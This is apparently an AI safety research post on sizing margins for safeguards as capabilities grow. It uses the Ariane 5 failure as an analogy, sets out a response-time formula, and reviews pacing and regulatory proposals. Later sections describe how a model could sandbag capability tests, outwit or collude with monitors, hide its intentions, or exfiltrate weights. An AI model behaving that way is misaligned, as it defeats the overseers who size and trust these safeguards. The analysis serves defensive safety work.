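Le Lann attributes the crash to a fault in "dimensioning", or sizing, rather than in the software. The software engineers had to store a quantity that depended on the rocket's speed, and only the people responsible for the whole rocket could tell them how large it would get. He argues that the rocket would have crashed in the same way if engineers had built the same conversion into a chip. The University of Bielefeld analysis also classes the accident as a requirements error, but partly blames the programming language, because a stricter language would have made the missing protection obvious to inspectors.

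Leveson points to complacency and to responsibility spread so widely that nobody understood the whole system. Jézéquel and Meyer deny that the failure was mainly a management problem, since the project had systematic procedures for documentation and review.

Much of this dispute is about which of several conditions to call the cause, when the rocket would probably have survived if any one of them had been absent. Nuseibeh's explanation is the most useful for sizing a safety measure. He thinks the developers' decision to save processing capacity was right when they made it, but nobody reviewed it when the requirements changed. He calls this a failure of risk management. A written limit would have helped such a review, but the reviewer would also have needed the new trajectory, as Garlington's objection implies.

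### Moving a safeguard to a new AI model

Like the Ariane developers, AI developers have good reasons to reuse a safeguard that has worked, because changing it can introduce new faults. But its margin may depend on facts about the old model that nobody has written down. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on the model being unable to plan much harm without writing it out. Limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights partly because the files are so large. If a new model is just as capable but its files are a fifth of the size, a thief can copy them in a fifth of the time.

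Some safeguards force a developer to re-examine them for each new model. A linear probe reads the internal activity of one model, so the developer has to retrain it for the next. A monitor that reads text will run on almost any model without changes, so it is easier to reuse, but the developer is also more likely to forget to recheck it. The Ariane guidance units also connected to the new rocket without trouble and passed their electrical tests.

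Developers could adapt the board's recommendations by listing each of a safeguard's assumptions, its limit, and the new model's measured value. Testing capabilities at set intervals provides some of the measured values, but not the limits. Developers should also test the safeguard on the new model itself, because an older model told to misbehave is a stand-in, like the software models that replaced the guidance units in the flight simulations.

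Someone with the authority to delay a release then has to compare the two columns. Within one company, that person would need information from both the team that built the safeguard and the team that trained the model. If a customer buys a model from one company and a monitor from another, the monitor's maker may not know when the model changes, and the model's developer may not know what assumptions the monitor was built on. Unless their contracts specify who has to recheck those assumptions, it is unclear which of the three is responsible.

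## Calculating a margin for an AI safety measure

Engineers knew Ariane 5's planned flight path before the launch, so they could have calculated how large a number its guidance software would have to hold. An AI developer has to size safety measures for models that don't exist yet, but it can still make a rough calculation:

required margin = g^T × E

Here g is the yearly growth in effective compute. T is the time, in years, the developer needs to notice that a measure is falling behind, test the new model and get a stronger measure working. E is how much more capability people later get out of the same model.

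The inputs in this example are illustrative. Effective compute grows 9x a year, as in the footnote to Anthropic's policy. The developer tests every three months, a round of tests takes one month, and building a stronger measure takes six months, so T is at most ten months. Later elicitation is equivalent to a 5x increase in effective compute, which is less than the gain from most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

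In ten months effective compute grows by 9^(10/12), or 6.2x, and 6.2 × 5 is about 31. The measure therefore has to keep working on a model with 31 times the effective compute of the last one that passed its tests. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81x a year and the required margin is 195x. The table also shows what happens if progress slows to half the original rate, which is 3x a year:

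| Response time | Growth of 3x a year | Growth of 9x a year | Growth of 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.5x | 6x | 7.2x |
| 4 months | 7.2x | 10x | 22x |
| 10 months | 12x | 31x | 195x |
| 24 months | 45x | 405x | 32,805x |

Anthropic's old 6x buffer would have covered a response time of only one month with these inputs, even at 9x a year.

Developers cannot test a safety measure on a model 31 times beyond any that exists, but they can test an old version of the measure on today's best model. At 9x growth a year, 31x takes about 19 months, so a measure built 19 months ago with a 31x margin should still work. If it fails, the margin was too small. A pass is weaker evidence that the same margin will be enough now, because models may gain different kinds of abilities over the next 19 months.

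### Why response time matters so much

In logarithms, the formula is

ln(required margin) = T × ln(g) + ln(E)

An error in E changes the required margin proportionally. If later elicitation is worth 10x instead of 5x, the margin doubles from 31x to 62x. Underestimating the rate of progress, ln(g), can raise the margin more, because T multiplies the error inside an exponent. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the margin rises more than sixfold.

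METR put the recent acceleration at Anthropic at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Applied to a starting rate of 9x a year, that range gives a required margin of 54x to 1,215x if the response takes ten months, and 13x to 45x if it takes four. The margin therefore depends less on the forecast when the response is faster. A developer can also measure its response time by running a drill, but can only guess at next year's growth.

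The formula treats growth as smooth, but a new model can bring a large jump. If a training run multiplies effective compute by ten and nobody tests the model partway through, the measure needs a margin of 50x no matter how quickly the developer responds afterwards. The formula also treats E as fixed, but fewer new techniques appear in four months than in ten, so the four-month figures are probably somewhat too high.

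### Ways to close the gap

A developer whose measure falls short of the required margin can strengthen the measure or change the inputs to the calculation. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development depends on: developing new capabilities safely, tracking risk, and holding capabilities back. Strengthening the measure or preparing an upgrade in advance is part of the first. Testing more often improves risk tracking, and restricting use or slowing capability growth is a form of restraint.

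| Change to the example | T | Margin at 9x a year | Margin at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 months | 31x | 195x |
| Test every month | 8 months | 22x | 94x |
| Prepare the upgrade, so that switching over takes a month | 5 months | 12x | 31x |
| Restrict the model until the upgrade is ready | 4 months | 10x | 22x |
| Halve the rate of progress | 10 months | 12x | 31x |

Preparing the upgrade and halving the rate of progress give the same margins because both halve T × ln(g).

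Testing more often helps least in this example because most of the ten months goes into building the upgrade. It can even backfire if hurried tests miss more. If they miss so much that E rises from 5 to just over 7, the benefit at 9x a year is gone. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 partly to avoid hurried tests.

Preparing the upgrade early saves more, and it doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4. The risk is building the wrong thing, because a team can prepare a better classifier months ahead only for a danger that someone has already described, such as biological weapons.

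If the developer restricts the model as soon as a test finds a warning sign, the old measure has to last only until the restriction takes effect. The developer loses sales or research time, and this works only for models it still controls. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes restricting every sufficiently capable new model from the start. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

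Under annawang's proposal, training could continue during the wait. Stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in methods would accumulate in the meantime. The measure might then face the jump that the formula leaves out.

### Proposals to slow development

Slower capability growth lowers the required margin for every safety measure, including those that nobody knows how to strengthen. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing that growth so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to slow it.

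Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the central provision, a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. The wait targets the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so it doesn't by itself stop a company from selling the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

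*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates what such waiting periods would achieve. Lifland has also estimated this. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, here means AI far more capable than people.

| Wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
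| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

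A two-month delay is equivalent to a factor of 1.4 in margin if capability grows 9x a year, and 2.1 if it grows 81x. For monitors that supervise AI research inside the company, the delay also gives testers two or three months with a model before it starts that work, so part of T passes before the monitor has to withstand anything.

Critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Lifland considers 60 to 90 days a good first step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't lead China by that many years, so he wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable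 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

Slowing American companies would probably slow Chinese ones too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because China also makes its own progress.

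Enforcement is also difficult because a company could secretly run a new model on unmonitored computers to do research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that regulators can't verify even a simple delay unless auditors check how the company uses all its computing power.

With such audits in place, a regulator could cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. That would cover the ten-month response time in the example. Larsen and Dean still think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable.

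Safety work can get money and computing power from sources other than capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company can also take computing power from its customers. Using it for safety early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk started lower. A 51% risk is still very high, but the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. This finding depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

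The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further than a fixed wait by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, effective compute would grow 27x at 9x a year, or 729x at 81x a year.

A power of this kind also needs a rule for when to use it. If the government acted only once it judged a model dangerous, the objections in Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, would apply. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so companies under commercial pressure would probably get weak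 arguments approved. Regulators might also favour some companies over others, or hold development back for too long.

Westover would start slowing immediately, for example by barring models less than six months old from AI research. This avoids judging each model but also delays harmless ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people support "pacing" without settling what it means, and that every mechanism so far has flaws. He still expects governments to try it soon, and worries that they will adopt a bad version if nobody has worked out a better one.

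The waiting period is worth having because it is simple and gives testers time, but it is too weak to replace a margin by itself. In the example with growth of 81x a year, the measure still needs a margin of 94x even with a two-month delay.

### Published proposals for margins

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to "leave some margin of safety" when they set risk thresholds. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at the level of a human expert, the threshold might be halfway to that level. More generally, the paper recommends setting the threshold where a model adds substantially to a risk, before the risk becomes severe. It also recommends ignoring the model's safeguards when setting some thresholds, because people can get around almost all safeguards.

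A safety margin that starts halfway to an expert's score may be much smaller than it sounds. Test scores often rise quickly through the middle of their range, so models could cover the second half in a single generation. To express this margin in time, a developer would need to find out how much effective compute separates the halfway score from the expert's.

If a trial measures how much a model helps an attacker, the developer can compare the upper end of the confidence interval, rather than the average, with the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, a larger trial is needed. Poor measurements widen the interval, so a developer who relies on them needs a wider margin between the average and the threshold.

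Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes the same idea from bank regulation. After the financial crisis of 2008, international rules called Basel III made banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and more again during credit booms. Mehta would similarly tighten the controls on AI models that companies use internally when the models are riskier or when the whole industry is advancing unusually fast. Risk depends on three factors:

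compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. In Mehta's hypothetical example, a research agent has 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying these gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the true autonomy and reach could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The regulator uses those values and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is about twice the first score and above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier.

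Mehta's second measure counts the hours that testers have spent attacking the model, and gives less weight to testers who depend on the company or have limited access. The agent's 1,680 hours count as only 588, short of the 1,000 that its tier requires. To make up the difference, the company would need about 840 more hours from outside testers who can fine-tune the model, or nearly 1,400 from its own team. The agent also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. Until an independent evaluation took place, it would lose most of its network access and couldn't get new users or tools.

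All the thresholds in the example are placeholders. Measuring autonomy against the industry's most autonomous system is also a problem, because a model's score falls whenever a competitor builds a more autonomous one, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage for watching the whole industry, but it is a poor basis for sizing one company's monitor.

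Tightening the rules during a surge matches the formula, since the required margin rises with g. Mehta's regulator would detect a surge by measuring growth over a recent period. American utilities used the same method and fell years behind the change in electricity demand. Mehta limits the lag by using a period of weeks to a few quarters and by adding tests that can tighten controls at once.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but no similar accounts exist for capability, and no central bank can rescue everyone if an AI system escapes control. Critics could say that the scheme imitates bank regulation without the conditions that make it work, and so gives false assurance. Mehta replies that the numbers are a starting point for trials that could prove them wrong. This is a fair defence of a pilot scheme, but it does not yet justify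 relying on the scores.

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether supervision is keeping up. A company could record how its researchers divide their time, what its AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems make high-stakes decisions or try to subvert supervision. The most demanding measure is a later review of how many faults in AI-produced work human checkers missed. No single measure is reliable, but if AI made more of the important decisions while faults increased, the company would have reason to worry.

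These measures can't provide a factor of safety. People disagree about how much supervision AI research needs, so Chan and colleagues track changes in the need instead of its absolute level. A company can find out that its margin is shrinking without knowing how much is left. Knowing that it is shrinking may be enough for the company to start an upgrade early, which shortens T.

### Dangers that a ratio can't cover

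The strongest objection is that any single number for the margin gives false confidence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this objection in detail in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which examines the policies of five AI companies and finds that none provides for assigning probabilities to its risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, published the paper in a series whose writers speak only for themselves.

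Part of their objection is that capability isn't one quantity. A model might enable someone to make an engineered pathogen because it has unusually good practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill, or because it can plan and delegate a long project. A filter with a margin of 31x against the first route may have none against the others. Nobody knows how often to test to catch every jump in capability, either. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, which assumes that a 1.5x increase can't produce a dangerous capability.

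A margin also protects only against dangers its designers thought of. Engineers once built pressure vessels with very thick walls and bridges with extra supports because they couldn't calculate the loads precisely. Some still failed through brittle fracture, in which metal cracks suddenly without stretching first, or flutter, in which wind makes a structure shake itself apart.

The objection is hardest to answer when a model works against its safeguards. The model might deliberately do badly on a capability test, so that the developer starts the calculation from too low an estimate. It might also outwit a weaker monitor, or cooperate with a monitor that is a copy of itself. Collman and colleagues argue that against a system good at finding gaps, protecting 99% of the possible routes could mean stopping only 1% of attempts. This is consistent with the games Engels and colleagues studied, in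 which supervision succeeded less often as the capability gap grew, although the decline was gradual.

Some critics doubt that good procedures can manage such risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even the best current standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

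Collman and colleagues supply part of a reply themselves. They want companies to estimate even the chance of disasters that nobody has foreseen, since a 20% chance calls for very different decisions from 0.2%. A developer can add that estimate to the calculation:

chance of failure = u + (1 − u) × m

where u is the chance that harm comes by an unforeseen route and m is the chance that a foreseen load exceeds the margin. If u is 5% and m is 2%, the total is 6.9%. A much larger margin that cuts m to 0.1% lowers the total only to 5.1%. The next effort should then go into reducing u, for example by giving outside testers more freedom to look for new dangers. The 5% would be little more than a guess, but a developer that leaves it out has in effect assumed zero.

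Another response is to set earlier warning lines. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, suggests breaking each dangerous ability into smaller ones that a model must have first. For instance, a model probably has to understand its own situation before it can deceive its developers over a long period. Testing for these components gives a developer more time and separates abilities that a single ratio combines. But it works only if every way of causing the harm requires at least one component on the list, and Collman and colleagues doubt that such a list can be complete.

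Lee and colleagues propose automatically updating the whole documented case for a system's safety after each new test result or incident, then having an outside body check the revised case. This brings newly discovered dangers into the calculation sooner, but it still leaves out dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

The most convincing reply is that a short response time also helps against surprises, because a developer that can restrict a model within a day doesn't need to have predicted what went wrong. This only works if the developer notices the problem while the harm is still small enough to contain. A fast response therefore protects well against an unexpected way of misusing a chatbot, but poorly against a model that hides its intentions until it can no longer be stopped.

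### Measures that suit the calculation

The formula works best for the safety buffers in capability tests, because the danger has been identified, the buffer and the growth are in the same unit, and a developer can check the ratio by testing a series of increasingly large models. It also works for a measure's capacity to handle more of the same work, such as storage for agents' records or computing power for monitors. There, g is the growth in the amount of work, and E can cover sudden peaks.

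This calculation suits a filter against a known kind of misuse less well, because effective compute is a poor guide to how hard the filter is to break. The developer should instead measure how many hours skilled testers need to break the filter with each new generation of AI assistants, and use that trend for g. The result will be too optimistic if attackers find a gap that the testers missed, so the developer also needs to be able to repair the filter within days.

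When one model supervises another, the Elo calculation is more suitable, because a ratio based only on the stronger model's growth would leave out any improvement in the supervisor.

The formula gives no usable answer for models whose weights have been stolen or published. Nobody can install a stronger safeguard on every copy, so T has no end and the required margin grows without limit. Raman and colleagues therefore want an especially wide margin before a company releases weights openly. For theft, it is more useful to calculate how long the security will hold, and the developer has to finish strengthening it before the model is worth stealing.

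A developer also should not use the formula for a monitor meant to catch a model that may be hiding its abilities. The calculation starts from the last model that passed its tests, and that model may have passed by hiding what it can do. Limits on what the model can access are a better choice because they don't rely on its honesty in tests, although a sufficiently capable model might find a way around those too.
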